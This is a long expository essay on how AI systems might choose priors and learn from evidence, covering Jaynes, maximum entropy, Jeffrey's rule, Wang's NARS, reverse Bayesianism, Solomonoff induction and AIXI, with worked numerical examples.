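In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) sought to base priors on more than convention. He applied his robot's rule that equivalent states of knowledge get the same probabilities by looking for changes that leave a problem essentially the same. For example, someone who knows nothing about the scale of a length should have the same prior whether they measure it in centimetres or inches. This requires a density proportional to 1 divided by the length, which gives the range from 1 to 2 cm the same weight as the range from 2 to 4 cm. If a square's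 side is between 1 and 4 cm, the probability that it is under 2 cm is therefore 1/2, and using the square's area instead gives the same answer.

Van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, so the total weight is infinite unless someone supplies a lower limit. Eagle also points out that some problems have no neat set of transformations that leave them unchanged.

### Three heads in three tosses

Suppose that someone tosses an unfamiliar coin three times and gets three heads. How probable is a fourth?

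With a uniform prior over θ, the answer is the average of θ⁴ divided by the average of θ³, which is (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5. After r heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior gives (r + ½)/(n + 1), or 7/8 here. The Haldane prior, which is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], gives r/n, or 1 here. Using the uniform prior is like starting with one head and one tail already recorded, the Jeffreys prior with half a head and half a tail, and the Haldane prior with neither.

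Jaynes derived the Haldane prior by imagining a population whose members had read conflicting newspapers and so held different beliefs about the chance of success. They all receive the same new evidence and update by Bayes' theorem. If the population as a whole is totally confused, he argued, the distribution of opinions should be the same afterwards, and only this prior has that property. He thought it suited cases like that of a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and sees one sample dissolve in water. The chemist concludes that the rest will dissolve too, while Laplace's rule gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will dissolve.

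Near-certainty is much less reasonable after three tosses of a coin. When every toss is heads, the Haldane prior doesn't give a posterior, because the total weight near θ = 1 is infinite. The probability of 1 is only a limiting value. After one head and one tail, the posterior is the uniform distribution. Jaynes concluded that the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both results are possible.

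Most people know more than that about coins. A dealer who trusts coins might start with a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails. The table compares this prior with the other three.

| Prior | Probability of heads after 3 heads in 3 tosses | After 300 heads in 400 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4/5 = 0.800 | 301/402 ≈ 0.7488 |
| Jeffreys | 7/8 = 0.875 | 300.5/401 ≈ 0.7494 |
| Haldane | 1 (limiting value) | 300/400 = 0.7500 |
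| Coin dealer | 53/103 ≈ 0.515 | 350/500 = 0.7000 |

After three tosses, the choice of prior can determine whether someone accepts a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $6 on tails. Someone with the uniform prior expects to lose 40 cents and refuses, while someone with the Jeffreys prior expects to gain about 12 cents and accepts. After 400 tosses, the estimates from the three formal priors differ by about an eighth of a percentage point, and the bet has an expected loss under all three. The dealer's estimate is still five percentage points lower because the dealer's prior counts for as much as 100 tosses.

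Kass and Wasserman consider Jeffreys's rules reasonable when there are plenty of data, but they warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. Four hundred observations are plenty for estimating the bias of one coin, but they would give a model with a thousand unknowns less than one observation per unknown.

### Maximum entropy

For cases where some information is available, Jaynes had another rule: choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possibility. With no information about a die, the rule gives 1/6 to each face. If someone knows only that the die's average score is 4.5, it makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower one, from roughly 5% for a one to 35% for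 a six.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the maximum entropy rule can conflict with conditionalization. Suppose a die's average is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face 1/6, and someone then learns that a throw came up odd. Conditionalization gives 1/3 each to one, three and five. Treating "odd" as a second constraint and maximizing entropy again gives about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because the average still has to be 3.5. A defender could fairly reply that the average described all throws and does not apply to the odd ones alone, but this requires the reasoner to know what each piece of information is about.

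Jaynes limited the rule to testable information, his term for information where it is clear whether any proposed distribution fits it. His example of untestable information is hearing that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100. This could be useful if Jones is a good judge, but Jaynes knew of no method for turning it into a prior. For continuous quantities, the rule also needs a starting distribution, and Kass and Wasserman note that choosing one is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

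### Learning a prior from similar cases

A prior can sometimes come from past data instead of an expert. Suppose someone has tossed 200 other coins from the same mint many times each. A hierarchical model treats each coin's chance of heads as a draw from a population of coins, puts a prior on that population, and updates beliefs about the population and the new coin together. Empirical Bayes estimates the population from the earlier coins and uses that estimate as the prior for the new one. If nearly all the earlier coins were close to fair, either method gives a prior much like the dealer's. Empirical Bayes is riskier when there are only a few earlier coins, because its simplest form ignores the uncertainty in the estimate.

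A hierarchical model still needs a prior for the population, though with 200 coins the exact form of that prior usually makes little difference. Someone also has to decide which earlier cases are similar enough to use, which is the same problem as deciding whether Tom counts as a miner or a Baptist. Neural networks trained on many tasks may learn something like a prior from those tasks.

### Meeting an unfamiliar domain

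Suppose a general AI system runs a factory, and a technician connects a new instrument without documentation. The instrument's readings lie between 0 and 8. The system doesn't know which quantity produces them or how, so it can't calculate a Jeffreys prior. It has no natural description of the problem either. If it spreads its credence evenly over the readings, a reading below 1 has a probability of 1/8. If the readings are volumes of cubes and it spreads its credence evenly over the side lengths, which lie between 0 and 2, the probability is 1/2.

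Expert knowledge is the most promising traditional source of priors. The system could ask the technician or find a manual, and a system trained on a large library may already know more about instruments than most statisticians. It could also use its records of other instruments, if it can tell which ones are similar. Expert knowledge and past records are both weakest when the domain is new to people as well as to the system. If the system can easily collect 400 readings, the choice among many priors would matter little, provided its model is roughly right. But if it has to decide whether to shut down a boiler after three high readings, the prior may determine its decision.

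A subjectivist can reply that probability theory was never meant to supply priors, just as deductive logic doesn't supply premises. People with different backgrounds should start with different opinions, and under certain conditions shared evidence will bring them together. Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* adds that a mind can judge a prior only by using its own. Someone born with a credence of 0.9 in winning the lottery could be coherent, and would think a credence of one in a hundred million was a mistake. Yudkowsky still considers that person wrong, because wishing doesn't change the odds. Eagle, who thinks more than one response to the same evidence can be rational, likewise sees no neutral standpoint for judging every standard of evidence. This defence is reasonable for people who already have opinions, but it is less useful to designers, who have to choose a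 machine's starting point or a training process that will produce one. They learn from it only that the result should be coherent.

The objectivist can reply that two copies of a machine with the same records should not disagree because of an arbitrary setting. Jaynes thought that personal opinions belonged in psychology, not applied statistics. He respected an engineer's judgement of a machine's reliability only because it rested on calculations of stress and wear, which could go into the analysis directly. The search for an impersonal rule goes furthest with the universal prior, a single prior over all computable processes.

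The objectivist has the better answer for a designer, when the rule gives one. Jaynes required testable prior information and, for continuous quantities, a problem that suggests which changes leave it the same. He said that meeting these conditions was largely a matter of formulating the problem more completely. For the factory system, that would mean finding out what the new instrument measures before choosing a prior for its readings.

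## What can count as evidence, and what can evidence never teach?

Suppose a technician tells the factory system that its new instrument measures the volumes of cubes. This would help the system choose a prior for the readings, but the system can conditionalize on the remark only if its designers included it among the statements that have credences. If all the system's statements are about numbers between 0 and 8, it has no credence in "the readings are volumes" and can't conditionalize on it.

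Conditionalization requires the evidence E to be a proposition in the system's language with a prior probability above zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E must also be everything the system has just learned. E then gets a credence of 1, and further conditionalization can never lower it, because the possibilities E ruled out stay at zero.

People break this last requirement whenever they forget something. A computer can store its evidence indefinitely, but it may have reason to doubt its own records. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius imagined a traveller to Shangri-La whose route is decided by a fair coin, with heads sending her by the mountains and tails by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians of Shangri-La replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains when she arrives. She knows all this. Suppose the coin lands heads. On the mountain road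 she is certain where she is, but once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5, even though nobody has altered her memory, because she would have the same memories either way. A machine whose operators may have overwritten its log has a similar reason to doubt its records.

Michael Titelbaum's repair allows a reasoner to lose certainties. If two possibilities fit everything the reasoner is certain of, both before and after its certainties change, its credences in them keep the same ratio. This gives the right answer for the traveller, but it includes no rule for when to stop being certain of something, so a machine would need a separate rule for withdrawing a sensor reading.

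### How the evidence was selected

The Monty Hall problem is named after an American game show host. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. She picks door 1, and the host opens door 3, which has no car behind it. Should she switch to door 2?

If the contestant conditionalizes only on "the car is not behind door 3", she gets a probability of 1/2 for each remaining door. But she has also learned that the host opened door 3, and the probability of that depends on how he chooses which door to open.

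| How the host chooses | Probability of what she saw if the car is behind door 1 | Probability of what she saw if the car is behind door 2 | Posterior for door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always opens another door without the car, at random if he has two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| He opens one of the other two doors at random, and might reveal the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He opens another door at random, but only if she has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

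Conditionalization gives the right answer in every row, provided that the contestant has a model of the host.

Scientific publications raise the same problem. Suppose a drug trial comes out positive 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% if it doesn't. If the company ran one trial and had promised to publish it whatever the result, a positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 16. If the company ran twenty trials and published only the best one, a useless drug would still yield a positive publication 64% of the time, so the same result multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. A machine that learns from the web learns from what people chose to post, so it needs hypotheses about why they posted it as well as about the subject itself.

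### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not the Harold Jeffreys of the Jeffreys prior) observed that experience often changes a credence without making anything certain. In his example, a gambler believes that the racehorse Mudrunner does well on mud. She looks at a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy. Jeffrey's rule takes her new credence in E, here called m, as its input and leaves her credences conditional on E and on "not E" as they were:

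new P(H) = m × P(H | E) + (1 − m) × P(H | not E).

Suppose she gives Mudrunner a 0.8 chance of winning on a muddy course and 0.3 on a dry one. If the look of the sky raises her credence in mud from 0.4 to 0.7, her credence in a win rises from 0.50 to 0.65. If she becomes certain of mud (m = 1), the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization, and her credence in a win becomes 0.8.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.7 as given and replaces the old credence in mud with it, instead of combining the old credence with the new evidence. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl and other AI researchers used an alternative that would describe the sky by a likelihood ratio. If such a sky is 3.5 times as probable before a muddy race as before a dry one, the odds of mud rise from 2:3 to 7:3, which is again a credence of 0.7. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the credence to about 0.89, whereas a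 second input of 0.7 under Jeffrey's rule would leave it at 0.7.

Jonathan Weisberg found a deeper problem with Jeffrey's rule. Suppose an agent glances at a jelly bean that looks red, and the agent's credence that the bean is red rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent has a credence of 0.1 that the lighting is tricky, and before the glance it considered the lighting irrelevant to the bean's colour. If it now learns that the lighting is tricky, it should become less sure that the bean is red. But Jeffrey's rule leaves its credence in tricky lighting at 0.1 given that the bean is red, and also at 0.1 given that it isn't. The agent therefore still treats the lighting as irrelevant to the colour, and its credence in red stays at 0.9.

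The agent can avoid this by conditionalizing on "the bean looks red". Suppose that 95% of red beans and 5% of other beans look red in normal light, and that all beans look red in tricky light. Seeing that the bean looks red then raises the agent's credence that it is red to about 0.62, and learning that the light is tricky returns it to 0.2. But the agent must have a proposition about appearances and a model of lighting before it looks. A machine has one advantage over a person here, because it can conditionalize on the exact list of numbers from its camera. It then needs the probability of that list for every combination of bean, lamp and camera fault that it considers.

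Some things people learn don't fit either rule easily. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn points out that conditionalization does not apply directly to learning a statement such as "if the pump fails, the alarm will sound". Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, proposes a more flexible rule for cases where learning that E is true also changes people's minds about what makes it true.

### What designers can put in but evidence can't

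The computer scientist Pei Wang based a general argument against Bayesian designs for AI on these requirements in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993). He distinguishes two kinds of condition behind a probability. In P(H | E), E is the explicit condition. The implicit condition is all the knowledge and principles that the designers used to choose the prior. In the screening example, the explicit condition is the positive result, and the implicit condition includes the population statistics, the studies of the test and the judgement that this woman is typical.

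An explicit condition must be a proposition in the system's language with a prior above zero, and the system must learn that it is simply true or false. The implicit condition has no such limits, so designers can use statistics, rough estimates and facts about things that the system has no words for. Wang imagines a system whose language includes "birds can fly" but has no name for a particular bird, Tweety. If the designers know that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly, they can take this into account when they set the prior, but if they find out afterwards, they cannot tell the system because its language cannot express the fact. Similarly, if the designers give a statement a prior of zero when a better-informed source would have given it 0.1, no later evidence can correct the error.

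The same knowledge can therefore shape the system's beliefs if it arrives before the designers set the prior, but have no effect if it arrives later. Wang adds that a system with a finite language can learn only a finite number of things by conditionalization. For example, three yes-or-no statements give eight possibilities. Each new piece of evidence has to rule out at least one possibility, so the system can learn at most seven things.

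Bayesians often write P(H | K), with K for background knowledge. Wang thinks this notation hides the problem because it makes the designers' knowledge look like a proposition that the system could have learned from evidence. In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) argues that this confusion leads people to seriously underestimate the limits of Bayesian methods.

Designers could give the system a richer language, but Wang thinks such fixes only make the problem less obvious. The language could include statistical statements, since "nine birds in ten can fly" is itself a proposition that can have a prior. It could also include names for birds that nobody has met yet. When Michaud (2025) raised the issue on a mailing list, in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?*, Wang listed several replies of this kind: an infinite set of possibilities, a language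 that describes every possible world, and extra variables that stand for unknown causes. He answered them with the example of English vocabulary. The alphabet is fixed, but people keep coining words, so nobody can maintain a distribution over a fixed list of them.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a distribution over strings of letters gives some probability to words that nobody has coined. However, the distribution covers only how those words are spelled. Before anyone had thought of podcasts, a system could have assigned a probability to the letters of "podcast" without any hypothesis about how many people would listen to one.

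### One number or two

Wang also objects that you can't tell from a single probability how much evidence it is based on. A credence of 0.5 in heads can come from knowing nothing about a coin or from having tossed it a thousand times. The difference matters when a system combines evidence from separate sources, which Wang calls revision. If one source supports 0.9 and another supports 0.5, the right answer depends on how much evidence each one has and whether that evidence overlaps, and the system can't work out either from the two probabilities alone.

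Wang contrasts revision with updating, in which new information replaces an old opinion. Under Jeffrey's rule, for example, the new credence in mud replaces the old one. He also classes the likelihood-ratio method as updating, which is less convincing because that method combines each new sign with the old credence.

His alternative is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It reflects his view of intelligence, which Wang (1995), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, defined as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Every statement in NARS has two numbers attached. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines them from the amount of positive evidence, w₊, and the total amount of evidence, w:

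frequency f = w₊ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k).

The constant k sets how much future evidence the system considers. Wang's default is 1, so confidence compares the evidence the system has now with what it will have after one more observation.

Suppose one report says that 90 of 100 birds could fly, and another says that 1 of 2 could. The larger report has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 100/101, or about 0.990. The smaller one has a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 2/3. With k = 1, the amount of evidence behind each report is c / (1 − c), which gives back 100 and 2. NARS weights the frequencies by these amounts:

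f = (100 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / (100 + 2) = 91/102 ≈ 0.892

c = 102 / (102 + 1) = 102/103 ≈ 0.990.

A plain average would have given 0.7, and replacing the old frequency with the new one would have given 0.5. The order of the reports doesn't matter. NARS merges the reports only if it can determine that they don't count the same birds. If they overlap, it keeps the one with the higher confidence, so the frequency stays at 0.9.

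High confidence means only that new evidence will change the frequency very little, not that the frequency is close to the truth. A frequency of 0 or 1 can still change with new evidence, unlike a credence of 0 or 1 under conditionalization. If every bird observed so far could fly, the frequency is 1, and seeing a single penguin lowers it.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can also keep track of the amount of evidence by using a distribution over the proportion of birds that can fly. If the system starts with a uniform prior and observes 90 birds that fly and 10 that don't, its distribution becomes Beta(91, 11), whose parameters are the two counts plus one. Adding one bird of each kind gives Beta(92, 12), with an expected proportion of 92/104, or about 0.885.

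This also distinguishes the two coins. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can start with Beta(1, 1), and seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses updates that to Beta(501, 501). Both give heads a probability of 0.5. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.667 but the second only to 0.5005.

NARS gives very similar answers. For betting, it uses the expectation (w₊ + k/2) / (w + k). With k = 1, this formula gives the same estimate as the Jeffreys prior, which is 91.5/103, or about 0.888, for the merged reports. With k = 2, the value Wang used in 1993, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

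In an earlier version of this reply, the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman proposed using the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to show how far a belief might change. Wang objected that if every test gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero, whether there were ten tests or a thousand. This is true of the results, but the standard deviation of the distribution over θ is above zero and shrinks with more tests. If that distribution starts out uniform, its standard deviation is about 0.077 after 10 successes in 10 tests and about 0.010 after 100 in 100.

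Wang also objects that a distribution over θ assumes that a true frequency exists, which a system that is always open to new evidence can't know. If the distribution is itself only an estimate, it needs another distribution over it, and so on without end. De Finetti had already shown a way around this. If someone thinks the order of results in an endless series doesn't affect their probability, their credences match some distribution over θ, whether or not they believe in a true θ. Order does matter when the world is changing, for example if a disease is making more and more birds unable to fly, but the NARS rule for merging reports ignores order too.

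The reply doesn't answer all of Wang's argument. Beta(92, 12) records how many birds the system has counted but not which ones, so it can't show whether a third report covers the same birds. Someone also had to choose the proportion of all birds as the quantity to estimate. If penguins turn out to need their own category, the system may not have kept the separate counts this requires. A larger Bayesian model could include species and sources, but only if its designers thought of them.

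NARS has drawbacks of its own. Wang accepts that NARS's beliefs do not form one consistent probability distribution, which leaves it open to the Dutch book and accuracy arguments. Its rules for drawing conclusions from two premises also treat the premises' numbers as independent. Jaynes objected to confidence factors because separate numbers for two statements don't show how the statements are related, and the same objection applies here.

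### Theories nobody had thought of

Sometimes the missing item is a whole theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher John Earman's example of a physics student who has just started to study general relativity. She first learns that the theory implies a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory doesn't. She forms a credence in Einstein's theory and lowers her credence in Newton's. This is reasonable, but it isn't conditionalization, because her credence in what she learned didn't rise to 1 from a lower value. She had never heard of the theory, so she had no earlier credence in any fact about it. Einstein already had the theory when he worked out the implication himself, so his case was different.

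Bas van Fraassen restricts conditionalization to evidence for which a person already has a plan. The student had no plan for this, so she breaks no rule, but she also gets no guidance from the restricted rule.

Another option is a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the theories on the list is true. Suppose the student starts with a credence of 0.8 in Newton's theory and 0.2 in the catch-all. When she hears of Einstein's theory, she can transfer 0.15 to it from the catch-all. This leaves Newton's theory at 0.8, although she has good reason to lower it. The catch-all also has no clear likelihood. Nobody can say how probable Mercury's orbit is if some unknown theory is true, so Bayes' theorem can't determine how much the orbit should have raised credence in the catch-all before Einstein.

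The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested doing without a credence in the catch-all, so that a scientist would have credences only on the assumption that one of the theories under consideration is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this into a rule for adding theories, on which any two old theories that stay under consideration keep the same ratio of credences. For example, suppose two theories have credences of 1/3 and 2/3. If a new theory gets 1/2, the old ones fall to 1/6 and 1/3, which keeps their ratio at 1 to 2. The student's credence in Newton's theory falls in the same way, because she now divides her credence among more theories.

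Earman objected that decisions need credences that don't depend on such an assumption. One possible reply is that the credences in Savage's small worlds already depend on a simplifying assumption.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, from axioms about choice in Savage's tradition. When a person becomes aware of new actions or outcomes, the set of possible states grows, and the rule preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the old states. Conditionalization also preserves ratios, but it removes states instead of adding them.

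### What a machine that invents concepts would need

A machine could estimate the probability of its catch-all hypothesis from experience. If the true cause was missing from its list in 5 of its last 50 diagnoses, 0.1 would be a sensible starting credence. It would be much harder to estimate how probable the evidence would be given a cause the machine has never thought of.

With Shimony's approach, the machine doesn't need that likelihood, but it has to choose x. To do so, it must check how well the new theory fits the old data, so it has to keep those data. Suppose the machine has recorded 100 coin tosses only as 50 heads and 50 tails. That is enough to estimate the coin's bias, but to check later whether the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, it would need the full sequence.

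If the machine invents many theories, how well a theory fits the data is, by itself, a poor guide to x. If it tries 1,000 arbitrary, unrelated rules for predicting ten tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets every toss right. The machine has to allow for all the rules it tried, including those it has since discarded.

The rule of preserving ratios also works only if the machine recognizes how a new concept relates to its old ones. In the screening example, a harmless condition that causes positive results was already part of "no cancer", so a physician who thinks of it should divide that hypothesis in two rather than add a third.

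A new concept can change which old hypothesis is more probable. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to a pump fault and a valve fault, and neither seems to explain a rattling noise. It then forms the concept of cavitation, in which bubbles collapse inside a pump, and infers that this would cause such a noise. The pump fault should now be more probable than the valve fault. A defender of the rule can divide this change into two steps. Forming the concept keeps the ratio at 1 to 1, and learning what cavitation sounds like changes it. The machine would also have to separate these steps, even when it takes them together.

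An agent that uses reverse Bayesianism needs preferences as well as credences. A household robot that has just formed the concept of an allergic reaction must decide how bad one would be before it can choose between two meals. The ratios among its old credences don't help with that. The universal prior is meant to spare a machine from ever having to add a theory, by including every theory it could invent from the start.

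## Can one prior serve for every problem?

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data, and shorter programs get more weight. Someone who uses it doesn't have to list hypotheses, consult an expert or choose between side lengths and volumes. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter claimed that Solomonoff had "completed the Bayesian framework" with a unique and universal choice of hypothesis class and prior.

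### A prior over programs

The definition starts from a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Suppose someone feeds it random bits by tossing a fair coin. The chance of entering a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs come up more often than long ones. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

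M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p, counting only the bits the machine has read by the time it has printed x. Ordinary conditionalization gives M(x1) / M(x) as the probability that the next bit is 1.

The table shows a toy version with four programs. It gives the credence in each program as the data 110110 arrive, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1.

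| Program | Length in bits | At the start | After 1 | After 11 | After 110 | After 110110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1 forever | 2 | 50% | 53% | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat 10 | 3 | 25% | 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat 110 | 4 | 12.5% | 13% | 19% | 89% | 98% |
| Copy the remaining input | 4, plus 1 per bit printed | 12.5% | 7% | 5% | 11% | 2% |

After the bits 11, the mixture gives a 79% probability to another 1, because the shortest program still has the most weight. The third bit is 0, which eliminates that program. The copying program is equivalent to assuming that the data are fair coin tosses. It can match any string, but its weight halves with every bit.

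The full prior includes every program, and many of them amount to random processes, such as a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. A second definition, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor, gives each computable process μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Under both definitions, M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. This breaks the probability axioms, but Solomonoff described a way to rescale the numbers to correct this.

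### Why the predictions converge

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable process μ generates the data, then

expected total of (M's probability of a 1 − μ's probability of a 1)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where the total runs over all future predictions. The constant is about 0.35. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors therefore add up to at most about 347. On average, no more than 34,700 of the infinitely many predictions can be off by 0.1 or more. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, considered this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. When the sequence is very simple, such as an endless run of 1s, convergence is especially fast, as Rathmanner and Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

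The proof relies on the fact that a mixture can't do much worse than any of its members. Suppose a predictor pays a penalty of −log₂ p whenever it gave probability p to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. Over a whole string, these penalties add up to −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave the string. Because M contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)),

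M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Taking logarithms shows that M's total penalty exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits, for strings of any length. In the toy version, "repeat 110" starts with a credence of 1/8, so the mixture's total penalty can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 3 bits. By the end of 110110, the difference is 2.98 bits. The last step of the proof uses the standard inequality that the expected extra penalty on each prediction, measured with natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared error. If the extra penalties have a finite total, so do the squared errors.

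The theorem assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning here that some program generates the data. It also limits only the total error, so a few serious mistakes could come at any time.

### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return an observation and a reward after each one. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the resulting observations and rewards, the universal prior over environments is

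ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over the programs q that return e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the action at step t is

aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t and "argmax" picks the action with the highest value. The formula considers every possible future. It averages over what the environment might return, using the probabilities from ξ, and assumes that the agent will take the best action at each later step.

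In the two-lever problem, for example, the expected rates are 0.45 on the left and 0.50 on the right. With two pulls remaining, starting on the left has an expected total of 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. Starting on the right gives 0.50 for the first pull. If that pull pays out, the agent's estimate for the right lever rises to 0.58, and otherwise the agent switches to the left lever at 0.45. The expected total is 0.50 + (0.58 + 0.45)/2 = 1.015, so the agent should start on the right. AIXI does the same calculation over all computable environments, but it is not part of the environment it reasons about.

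According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. Shane Legg and Hutter used this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.

### No computer can calculate it

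Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, but no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that runs forever. A computer can instead estimate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints x. This estimate rises towards the true value. A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so although it eventually converges to the right value, it can get worse along the way (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

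No other definition could avoid this problem entirely. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap's logic of induction that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a string by always adding the bit that the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. For Laplace's rule of succession, this process goes as follows:

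- The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0.
- It then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 1.
- After one 0 and one 1 it is back at 1/2, so the third bit is 0.

The result is 010101…, and Laplace's rule never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, although a very short program prints the whole string. Adding "alternate 0 and 1" to the predictor's hypotheses fixes this case, but another string defeats the improved predictor in the same way.

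Solomonoff replied that his prior can still be a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time. Also, no approximation learns every computable pattern, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. A defender could say that, on a fixed machine, an approximation is closer to the ideal if it runs more programs for longer. Sterkenburg thinks this is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly needs the mathematics.

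### Which universal machine?

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so different universal machines give different priors. Suppose a second machine swaps two codes from the toy version, so that "repeat 110" takes two bits and "print 1 forever" takes four. After 11, the first machine gives another 1 a probability of 79% and the second gives it 21%. The choice of language can also bring back Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. In most languages, predicting that emeralds will stay green takes less code than predicting a change to blue in 2031. In a language with "grue" built in, the program for green would need the date instead.

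The standard reply is the invariance theorem. If a program of c bits lets machine U imitate machine V, then every string's complexity on U is at most c bits more than its complexity on V. An imitation program of 1,000 bits therefore adds at most about 347 to the bound on the total squared error. This is a good reply for a system that will make billions of predictions about the same process, but it does not help the factory system decide whether to shut down a boiler after three readings. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, the choice of machine can change the complexity by any amount.

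The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine. He modeled universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines. He found that no such distribution exists. Another proposal accepts only machines that a reference machine can simulate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

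AIXI has a more serious problem, because its choices determine what evidence it gets. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no invariance theorem can hold for it. Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment ν that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent obeys the policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent disobeys. They then form a new universal prior:

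ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the policy is always to pull the left lever. The agent begins with about 99% of its credence on ν. As long as it obeys the policy, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio of its credences in them. Disobeying has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because it earns reward only under ξ. The left lever has an expected value of 0.45, so AIXI pulls it forever and never learns that the right one gives a reward 70% of the time. It does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, as the convergence theorem requires.

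Such priors are also hard to rule out by requiring short imitation programs. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the original. For the original to imitate the dogmatic machine, the extra length includes the length of the policy, but "always pull left" is a short policy. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime, under which every action looks equally good until the end. They consider the machines behind both priors unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. The intelligence measure has the same weakness. An AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if the test uses the right prior.

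Extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as though it were true. An agent with the dogmatic prior would occasionally draw a hypothesis that recommends the right lever, and a single reward from that lever would refute ν. But an agent that tries actions it expects to be harmful will sometimes be right about them. Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent designed to explore enough to perform well in the long run on any machine, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its performance guarantee also still holds if it enters a trap, because the best possible reward from inside the trap is low too.

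### Does it justify preferring simple theories?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence. Supporters of the universal prior often present it as a foundation for this advice, because it gives shorter programs more weight and its predictions provably converge.

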